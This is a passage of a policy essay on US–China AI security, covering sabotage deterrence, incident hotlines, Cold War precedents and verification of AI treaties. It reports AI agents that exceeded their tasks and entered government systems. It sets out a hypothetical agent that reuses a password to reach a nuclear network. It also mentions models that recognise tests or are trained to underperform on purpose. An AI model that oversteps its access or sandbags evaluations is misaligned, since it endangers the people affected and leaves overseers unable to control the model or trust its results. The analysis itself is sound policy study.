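The two approaches rest on different forecasts. If AI improves gradually, a state has time to respond to a rival's advances, and protected data centres should cause little alarm. If a recursion could give one state a decisive lead within months, protection might convince the other that it has to strike before the defences are complete. Mazarr's promises would be least believable in that situation. He partly recognises this when he says they can't solve the problem on their own.

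Leaving data centres exposed could also undermine Hendrycks and colleagues' own nonproliferation plan, because a weakness that lets Chinese intelligence observe an American project might also let criminals in. A developer could guard the weights closely while leaving the building and its power supply vulnerable, but that would do less to help a rival see what was happening inside.

### When the rival publishes its weights

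Destroying Moonshot's data centres would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that others have already downloaded. Sabotage under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) could therefore affect only the development of the next model, or the use of a large computing cluster to automate research with the current model.

Publishing a model also removes part of the reason for an attack. A state that gives everyone its best model doesn't have a monopoly on it, although a country with more chips can use it on a larger scale. China's open releases should therefore give the United States less reason to fear Chinese dominance than an equally capable secret project would.

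A laboratory might publish an older model while keeping a stronger one secret. Open-weight releases would then reassure a rival only if the rival could learn some other way what remained unpublished. A state that feared sabotage might threaten to release its secret weights if attacked, so that an attacker would gain little by destroying the data centre. That threat would be most useful to a state that cared more about avoiding foreign dominance than about who else obtained the model.

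### A shared power to switch projects off

Under a multi-sovereign variant of MAIM, states would try to remove the problems of secrecy and dispersal by putting most of the world's frontier compute under an international organisation, in a few remote and closely monitored sites. The organisation would develop advanced models there and could cut off a member that broke the rules. Separately from the organisation, member states could vote to halt development, perhaps with only 30% in favour. In an emergency, a state could still strike a site on its own.

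With 20 members, any six could stop a project, so a powerful country could not protect one just by winning over most of the others. The low threshold would also make false alarms and political obstruction more likely. The organisation could be dangerous if its own staff or a government took control of it, which is why each state would keep the option of a strike.

The plan would make sabotage easier to aim and less likely to kill bystanders. But it first requires the United States and China to give up most of their independent control over frontier models, and in 2026 both governments have been tightening that control. Supporters suggest that other countries could press the two to join by announcing which AI projects they would attack. Those countries would face MAIM's original difficulty of convincing a nuclear power that they were willing to strike its data centres.

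## Accidents, false attribution and crisis communication

Two states with frontier models could end up in a confrontation that neither chose. An AI agent might exceed its task and enter a foreign system, someone in a third country might use one state's open-weight model to attack the other, or a state might mistake ordinary spying for preparation for war. The victim would have to respond before it knew what had happened. A threat of retaliation that deters deliberate attacks could make an accident much worse.

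### Attacks that nobody ordered

AI agents have already acted on outside systems in ways their developers did not intend. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been accessed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that the government learned of the breach only in September. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Fortune reported that in one case, Philadelphia police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident.

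These incidents seem to have done little harm, and Australia is an American ally. But if the model had accidentally entered a Chinese military network instead, Washington could not have warned Beijing until the company noticed the problem and told someone in government.

Even rare mistakes become likely when there are enough agents. If each agent had a one-in-a-million chance per day of entering a foreign military network (an invented figure), a country running 10,000 of them would cause about four incidents a year.

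Military agents could be more dangerous because their operators would build them to attack. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that rivalry pushes states to field such agents before testing them fully. A state can use an agent to coerce a rival by threatening its electricity or water. It might also want an agent that retaliates automatically if its leaders are dead or cut off, especially if it can't afford a large nuclear force. Unlike a malfunctioning drone, which eventually runs out of fuel, a malfunctioning agent can copy itself and keep running. However, a frontier model needs several servers to run, so it would spread less easily than ordinary malware. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind.

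Officials might wrongly treat an open-weight model's country of origin as a clue to the attacker's. Suppose hackers in a third country use a Chinese model, running on hijacked Chinese servers, to attack an American port. The model and the servers would both point to China, though neither would show that Beijing was involved. Some attackers might want to cast suspicion on China in this way. Beijing could truthfully deny responsibility, but it would struggle to prove that none of its own hackers had taken part.

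A state may correctly identify who broke into its network but mistake espionage for preparation for sabotage. Spies and saboteurs need much the same access, and may look identical until the saboteur gives the final command. American intelligence already believes that Chinese hackers are preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, so American officials would have good reason to interpret a new Chinese foothold that way. Chinese officials who know about Cyber Command's policy of constantly entering foreign networks could make the same inference about an American one.

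One accident may already have nearly caused a war. In September, Biddle (2026) wrote in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that AI had brought the two countries close to conflict. But Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) reports that nobody had independently verified what appears to be the same incident by 2 October, so Biddle's account is weak evidence about how likely such a war is.

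### One intrusion from the victim's side

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario from the dialogue's participants in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network or launches a military cyber operation. The victim may have only minutes to decide whether the other government attacked. The following version uses invented details, and the two countries' roles could be reversed.

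During a hypothetical confrontation over Taiwan, a Chinese military unit sends an AI agent to map the computers that manage American supplies in the Pacific. The agent finds a password that also works on a neighbouring network, and logs in. Nobody in the unit knows that the second network carries messages for American nuclear forces.

The American operators notice that a communications relay has failed. Relays sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, so the operators start by looking for a fault. A few minutes later they find an unfamiliar program that could read or block messages. It hasn't blocked any yet, but this doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker could be waiting for the right moment.

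The operators then trace the program to a server that American intelligence has previously linked to the Chinese army. The link is correct, but the evidence would look the same if a third country had hijacked the server. The evidence also doesn't show whether anyone in Beijing ordered the intrusion. To learn that, investigators usually need an intercepted conversation or a human source, and they are unlikely to get either in ten minutes.

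By this time an American defensive system has automatically disabled the server. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, a participant in the dialogue, warns that the other side could mistake such a response for an attack. If the server also supports Chinese air defences, officers in China see the United States disabling those defences during a crisis. Because they don't know what their own agent did, it looks to them as if the United States struck first.

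The president has to decide based on incomplete and contradictory reports. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems can speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. If the president waits, the program might cut off communication with American nuclear forces. If the president puts those forces on higher alert, China may detect the change and treat it as confirmation that an attack is coming.

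### How much the intrusion should change the victim's mind

The same intrusion should cause much more alarm in a crisis than in peacetime. Suppose there is a 50% chance of seeing an intrusion like this in a given week if China is about to attack, and a 2% chance if it isn't. The table uses more invented figures to show how likely an attack would be after such an intrusion.

| What Washington knows | Chance that China is about to attack |
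| --- | --- |
| Peacetime, before the intrusion | 0.01% |
| Peacetime, after the intrusion | 0.25% |
| Crisis, before the intrusion | 5% |
| Crisis, after the intrusion | 57% |
| Crisis, after Beijing also calls to say it was an accident | 50% |
| Crisis, after Beijing calls and visibly shuts the agent down | 8% |

The call alone is weak evidence of an accident because an attacker would also have reason to make it. In the table, the assumed probability that Beijing would call is 80% if the intrusion was an accident and 60% if it was planning an attack. Shutting down the agent is much stronger evidence because an attacker would be giving up access it needed. In the last row, the assumed probability that an attacker would do both is only 5%. A crisis channel is therefore most useful when the caller can offer something the other side can check, such as the address of the server that controls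 the agent.

States can partly avoid the need to decide within minutes. In November 1979 American warning computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and stood down. A cyber intrusion can't be checked so simply, but a president with other ways to reach the nuclear submarines can wait for investigators even after losing one network. Backup communications could therefore do as much as a hotline to prevent a hasty decision, though not if the leader wrongly believed that the backups had failed too.

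### What the experts proposed

Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang suggested similar limits, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government can tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

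These rules would stop a government from delegating some attacks to machines, but they wouldn't have stopped the agent in the example, whose operators had ordered only a mapping exercise. The unit would have needed technical limits on where its agent could go, and it couldn't have excluded a nuclear network it didn't know about. The United States could hardly give China a list of such networks, because the list would also help China attack them.

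Human approval can also become a formality, since an officer who has to approve 300 automated actions an hour has only 12 seconds for each. Jiang therefore wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different practices. A strict definition would slow down cyber defence, where an intruder may finish before anyone has read the alert. The two governments might find it easier to agree on strict approval for attacks and looser approval for measures that affect only a state's own computers, such as disconnecting one. In the example, cutting off the American network would have been much safer than disabling the Chinese server.

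Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when the experts published them in September.

### What the governments have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers the decision to launch but not the systems that inform it. A president could personally order a launch because of a false warning from an AI system without breaching the statement. The statement also does not mention cyber attacks on nuclear command networks.

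The next step came with Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. The weekend before the main talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Each government then published its own text. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the American one, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the relevant parts of both. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full Chinese version as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

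| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
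| Incident channel | Agreement to establish one "for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The differences are small, but the one over terminology could matter. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. Most researchers reserve "super intelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could say that the agent involved wasn't superintelligent.

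According to the Chinese text, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the plan to speed up this work. China's separate account of the White House talks quotes Xi as saying that "AI must be kept under human control", without mentioning weapons (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026)).

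Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said that, under their understanding, people "should always be involved in any military decisions" an AI system makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second phrase is narrower, because it applies only to major actions. Later in the same interview he described the agreement as covering major military operations, but didn't say whether a cyber attack counts as one (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word the two countries used in 2024 for nuclear weapons, since an officer who approves a list of targets without reading it is arguably involved.

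The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as calling for communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Beijing may accept Bessent's description and have left it out, but so far the only source for the military understanding is one American official. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders had favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them.

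### The November round and the missing details

No public report seems to confirm that the planned November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for pre-release testing of advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, the governments still had not announced a separate date a week later. Xinhua's account of the summit doesn't mention a round of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' own discussion as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

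As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argues, in an analysis summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria a technical failure could still look like an attack.

The Chinese and American bureaucracies are also poorly matched. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry handles AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States has no equivalent office and divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others. The Treasury Secretary has led the recent talks, but if an incident happened overnight, the Treasury would be unlikely to know whether an American military AI agent had malfunctioned.

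### Why this is not arms control

Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power or come with any means of verification or enforcement. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps to make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. They aim to prevent accidental and unintended escalation rather than to limit weapons. (The Shenzhen understanding comes closer to a limit on use, but it too lacks a published text or any way to check compliance.)

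Lonergan describes the US and Chinese governments as wanting to win a competition over AI while fearing some of its consequences, especially for nuclear decisions. An incident channel lets them address that fear without conceding anything in the competition, which makes this kind of confidence-building measure easier to agree on. The United States tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen summit, but the leaders still discussed guardrails. A treaty limiting models would probably have been much harder to separate from the chip dispute. Trump said on the day of the summit that he would not allow strong regulations to suppress the technology.

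Such measures don't stop a government that wants to attack, and it might even use the channel to lie. They help only when both governments want to avoid a war and are in danger of misunderstanding each other. All the accidents described above meet both conditions, but the channel still depends on some trust between the governments, and trust is lowest during a crisis.

The United States and China may not fear the same incidents. Lonergan notes that China considers AI a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might want a warning about an American model that spreads political material in China, but Washington would probably regard that material as free speech. A channel that carried complaints about both political content and security could soon fill with arguments unrelated to preventing a war.

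### The Cold War record

The first hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow sometimes took hours to deliver and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link. They chose a teletype over a telephone because leaders can read a written message carefully and are less likely to misjudge its tone. Operators tested the link around the clock.

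The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, killing 34 of its crew, and at first Washington didn't know who was responsible. A nearby American aircraft carrier sent planes towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, what the planes were doing, so that Moscow wouldn't think the United States was entering the war. The message was short and specific, and Soviet forces in the area could compare it with what the planes did next.

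The 1971 agreement on accidents is an even closer model for an AI channel. It required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Each side also had to report signs of interference with its missile warning systems or related communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement was binding, but it didn't reduce either side's arsenal. Unlike the public texts of 2026, it specified in advance which events officials had to report. If China and the United States adopted a similar clause on interference, it would fit the intrusion in the example almost exactly.

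A year later the two navies addressed a more routine danger: their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other at sea, sometimes causing collisions. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks, for instance by aiming guns at a passing ship. Naval officers from both countries met regularly to review complaints, and continued to do so after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But while a captain can see and film a ship that comes too close, a network operator may not find a foreign AI agent for months, and the government that sent it may deny that it exists.

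The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 only two days later, after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Governments negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months. Other countries eventually detect radiation that crosses their borders, so concealment has limited value. An AI agent may enter a foreign network without the victim noticing, which gives the agent's owner more reason to say nothing.

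Governments have since used some Cold War communication links to send messages about hacking. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange arms control notices, for serious cyber incidents. The Obama administration used that link in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the US presidential election. The warning arrived, but the interference was deliberate, so there was no misunderstanding for a better link to clear up.

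### When nobody answers

Crisis communication between the United States and China has a poor record. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The US government said it had misidentified the building, partly because of outdated maps. Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin had a direct line, but Jiang did not take Clinton's call for about a week, and the Chinese government never accepted the explanation. An American president who blamed an AI agent's mistake for an attack on a Chinese network would probably face the same disbelief.

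In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. The two countries agreed on a defence hotline in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne quotes, attributes such silences to the way China makes decisions. Officials don't want to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Lower-ranking officers have little freedom to act on their own. If China is slow to answer whether or not it is responsible, Washington can infer very little from its silence, but a frightened president could easily take it as a sign of guilt.

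Chinese officials have long suspected that crisis hotlines make American forces bolder near China's coast, because a commander who expects to talk his way out of a collision may take more risks. On that view, refusing a call avoids rewarding the behaviour that made it necessary. The planned military memorandum could help if it allowed duty officers to exchange basic facts before their leaders had agreed on a position. An officer could confirm that the message had arrived, say whether the activity was continuing and promise another call within the hour, all without admitting fault.

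### Reporting an accident without giving away a secret

The channel would work best for accidents at private companies, because a government can report that a commercial agent has malfunctioned without revealing much about its own intelligence services. But the government needs to hear from the company first. The United States and China could each require developers to report certain incidents to their own government within hours, even before the two countries had agreed on what to tell each other. The delays in 2026 suggest that companies would need to notice stray agents much sooner as well as report them faster.

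Military accidents are harder to report. In the Taiwan example, Beijing would have to admit that it had an agent inside American supply networks, and giving details could expose others like it. If Washington asked about the intrusion, it would reveal that it had found the agent. Each side therefore has reason to stay silent until the danger is obvious, when a message may come too late.

If the two countries reported every stray agent, duty officers might receive hundreds of trivial alerts and miss the important one. But the channel couldn't prevent an early misunderstanding if it were used only after an incident had caused serious damage. The 1971 agreement suggests a reasonable compromise: report any unexplained activity in a few especially dangerous systems, whether or not it has done harm. Nuclear command and missile warning would be the obvious ones to start with. The governments could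 define these systems by function, so that neither had to reveal where its networks were.

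## Checking what a rival is building

An incident channel can work without either government checking the other's claims, but an agreement to limit AI probably couldn't. A state that kept to the limits might fall dangerously behind a rival that cheated, so both sides would want verification, which means checking compliance without relying on the other side's word.

### What an inspector could observe

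An agreement might limit the number of chips a state holds, the computation used to train a model, the model's capabilities, the ways people use it, or the research that laboratories do. Some of these leave much more evidence than others.

| Possible limit | What an inspector could observe | What would be hard to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips held | Factory and sales records, chips in declared buildings | Chips in undeclared buildings |
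| Size of training runs | Chip numbers, running time, power use, logs | Runs at undeclared sites |
| Capabilities | Test results for models the state hands over | Models it keeps back, and abilities the tests miss |
| Deployment | Work done in declared data centres | Use on a few chips, or of downloaded copies |
| Research | Code, plans and staff at known laboratories | Small experiments |

Most proposals focus on chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that electricity has too many other uses to be a good measure of AI work, and that data and algorithms take up too little space to find. Under their scheme, each state would declare its large data centres and what they do. Inspectors would check that the declared work was genuine and permitted, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work, and that no large data centre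 was missing from the list.

A government that plans to cheat can choose which of these checks to face. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but find only 20% of secret sites, the government would build a secret site, and its risk of discovery would be 20%.

### Finding the data centres

Satellites already photograph the whole world in visible and infrared light without the rival state's permission. Analysts mainly look for cooling equipment. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a site with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

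One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better than public researchers. But a state can also disguise a large site or put it underground. It might also build one underwater, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had established whether underwater sites could be large enough to train frontier models, or seriously studied how easily others could detect them. Baker and colleagues add that few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, so a government that hired them would increase the number of people who could reveal it.

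Electricity records can also help identify suspicious sites, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most offices and shops. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, so inspectors can't tell from the records what a site does. They would also need the local power company's cooperation, and a cheating government could order the company to falsify its records or could give the site its own generators.

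Inspectors could realistically visit every large data centre, but not every small one. According to a 2023 estimate, there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors could instead follow chips from the factory, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines they require, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could track almost every new chip to a declared data centre, and that governments could halt production at any factory that refused to cooperate.

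China would have to accept this for its own chip factories, which it is building up so that foreigners can't control its supply. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home.

Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it was looking only for large sites.

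Most of the records needed for such a count exist, but an international register of chips is still only a proposal. A state could evade one by hiding chips before the register opened, or by later reporting working chips as scrapped. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check random samples of chips throughout their lives, including when their owners destroy them.

### Watching what declared chips do

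Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit them. Cameras with tamper-evident seals could show that nobody had moved the chips between visits, and inspectors could examine the building during construction to rule out hidden rooms. Nuclear inspectors already do both. But a camera can't show whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

The chips themselves could record what they run. Many already have a feature called secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run. That software could sign a record of every job, including the code and data it used. But the state under inspection holds the chips and can take its time attacking them. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such protections, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security chip. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware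 flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither on-chip metering of computation nor cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model yet meets the standard that international proposals assume.

Separate devices avoid some of these difficulties, because engineers can add them to existing chips and both governments can examine the design. Network taps would record a sample of the data passing between servers, and sensors would measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals. Analysts would compare these recordings and readings with the work the state had declared. But a state could encrypt the traffic or hide a small job within the sensors' margin of error. The most thorough taps would need redesigned networking hardware, and the software to interpret the recordings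 is incomplete.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would remove one obstacle to verification between the United States and China, since each would suspect a processor supplied by the other. Inspectors would still have to interpret the raw evidence that the method provides about declared clusters.

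### Checking one training run

Suppose a state declares that it trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, using 20,000 H100s for 60 days. These figures are invented. Training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the declared run required:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in this kind of work, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds. The most that the chips could have done is:

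20,000 × 10¹⁵ × (5.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a well-run training job typically reaches about 40% of their maximum computing speed. The declared run comes to 39%, so the declared figures are plausible.

If the state had declared only 8.5 trillion tokens, the run would come to 20% of the maximum. Either its engineers did a poor job or the chips were also doing something else. Idle chips use much less electricity than busy ones, so the inspector would check the power meter. If the site drew its full 20 megawatts throughout, the state would have to explain where the other half of the computation went. It might blame inefficient code, which the inspector could test by running the code and measuring its speed.

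An inspector could use the logs for a closer check. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished weights. The inspector could pick stretches of the run at random, repeat each one from its starting copy with the declared code and data, and see whether the result was close to the next saved copy. If the run had 1,000 stretches and the state had faked 50 of them, repeating 60 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. Those repeats would occupy 1,200 similar chips for 60 days. Repeated runs rarely match exactly because small rounding differences build up, so an inspector has to accept near matches. A state might exploit that tolerance to pass off results it never computed. Baker and colleagues therefore want further tests for forged records, some of which researchers have yet to develop.

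If the inspector's total could be wrong by even 10%, the state could hide about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in the declared run. That is about four times the limit in the strictest treaty proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, which would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations.

### What a hidden site would do to the check

The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, say that auditors can verify constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. The training-run check supports this for data centres the auditors know about. But the state in the example could copy the weights to an undeclared site and continue training the model there. Every record at the declared site could still be true, and the inspector would find nothing wrong.

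The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three proposed limits on a training run, assuming H100s working at 40% of their maximum.

| Hidden chips | Limit of 10²⁴ operations | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can find most sites with 10,000 chips if the owners don't try to hide them. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore be fairly robust, since a site just small enough to escape detection would need years to exceed it, whereas it could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

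The higher limit is easier to verify because it permits more models, possibly including some that are already dangerous. It would also do little to restrict further training of existing models, which takes much less computation than training new ones. One proposal caps such training at 10²³ operations, which 1,000 hidden chips could exceed in about three days.

### Testing the finished model

Governments could avoid these calculations by limiting a model's capabilities and testing for them. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI already run such tests. Completing a cyber attack in a test shows that a model is capable of one, but failing proves much less, because the model might succeed with more tokens, as GPT-5.3 Codex did. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, and a developer could train a model to do badly on purpose.

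Scher (2026) writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that it is not currently feasible to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. Inspectors could show that a state had broken a ban on models with some dangerous ability, but not that it had kept to the ban. Fujimoto and Benz compare checks on AI models with those under nuclear treaties, where inspectors take physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Research into the internal workings of models hasn't yet produced evidence that experts would accept in the same way.

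Tests could still give inspectors reason to investigate if a state had promised to stop certain research and its next model was unexpectedly good. But researchers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities from the resources that went into it, so they would struggle to say what counted as unexpected. A state could also withhold its best model from testing.

### Asking the people who know

An engineer who knows about a secret data centre can reveal it whatever its size. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Frontier projects have employed many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for an early Gemini model. If each of 300 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would report it. With 30 people, the chance would fall to 26%.

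The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden despite its enormous staff, which is a reason not to rely on this calculation. The chances that each person leaks are not really independent, because a government can choose loyal staff, watch them and tell most of them very little.

Scher suggests stronger incentives for whistleblowers. The American securities regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for the informant's family. It could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors interview staff and allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though no member has ever done so. Scher also considers lie detectors, but scientists haven't established that they work reliably for screening.

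AI could weaken all of these methods. If models do most of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, and the models won't report violations unless someone has trained them to.

### Research that fits on one server

Algorithmic research is the hardest activity to check. A better training method lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so it weakens any limit on chips or training runs. If researchers halve the computation needed to train a dangerous model, a limit of 10²⁵ operations permits a model that previously took 2 × 10²⁵.

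Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide, or around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s fit in one server and could perform that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations bring their full benefit only in large training runs. A secret research group would therefore eventually want more chips, which would make it easier to find. If it tried to use a declared data centre, inspectors could review the training code and notice an unfamiliar method, but that wouldn't help if the group also had a large secret site.

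Scher lists 28 possible methods. For known laboratories, he favours automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do, with humans checking only suspicious results. Other options include monitoring software on researchers' computers and permanent auditors, like the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every power plant since 1978. Governments could easily misuse some of these methods to spy on critics or suppress legitimate science.

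Scher also expects that making the research illegal would cut effort to perhaps 1–10% of its earlier level, though he admits this is speculative. The estimate is more believable for companies and academics than for a government that has decided to cheat, since that government also decides whom to prosecute. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, and he remains unsure how easy verification would be. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

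### When inspection gives away too much

States could solve many of these problems by letting inspectors go everywhere, but they rarely agree to that. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is often because transparency conflicts with security. Inspection has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state gains a military advantage.

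Their mathematical model makes both requirements explicit. If we ignore the lower value that states place on future gains, a state has no reason to cheat when:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the reward the cheating state would lose, *G* is what it would gain from the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the effort. With invented values of 10% for *λ*, 60 for *S*, 300 for *G* and 5 for *k*, cheating has an expected gain of 25. If spies and satellites alone give a 20% chance of detection, the expected loss is only 16.8 and the deal fails. If inspectors raise that chance to 50%, the expected loss is 33 and the deal can hold. However, if the inspectors would also learn enough to make an attack worthwhile for their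 own government, the inspected state will refuse to let them in.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The agency responsible for hiding the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, so inspecting it would have exposed his security arrangements. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, and the dispute contributed to the 2003 invasion.

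Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed that its military stocks were dangerously low. Satellites later made the first American–Soviet limits on missile forces possible by letting each side count the other's silos.

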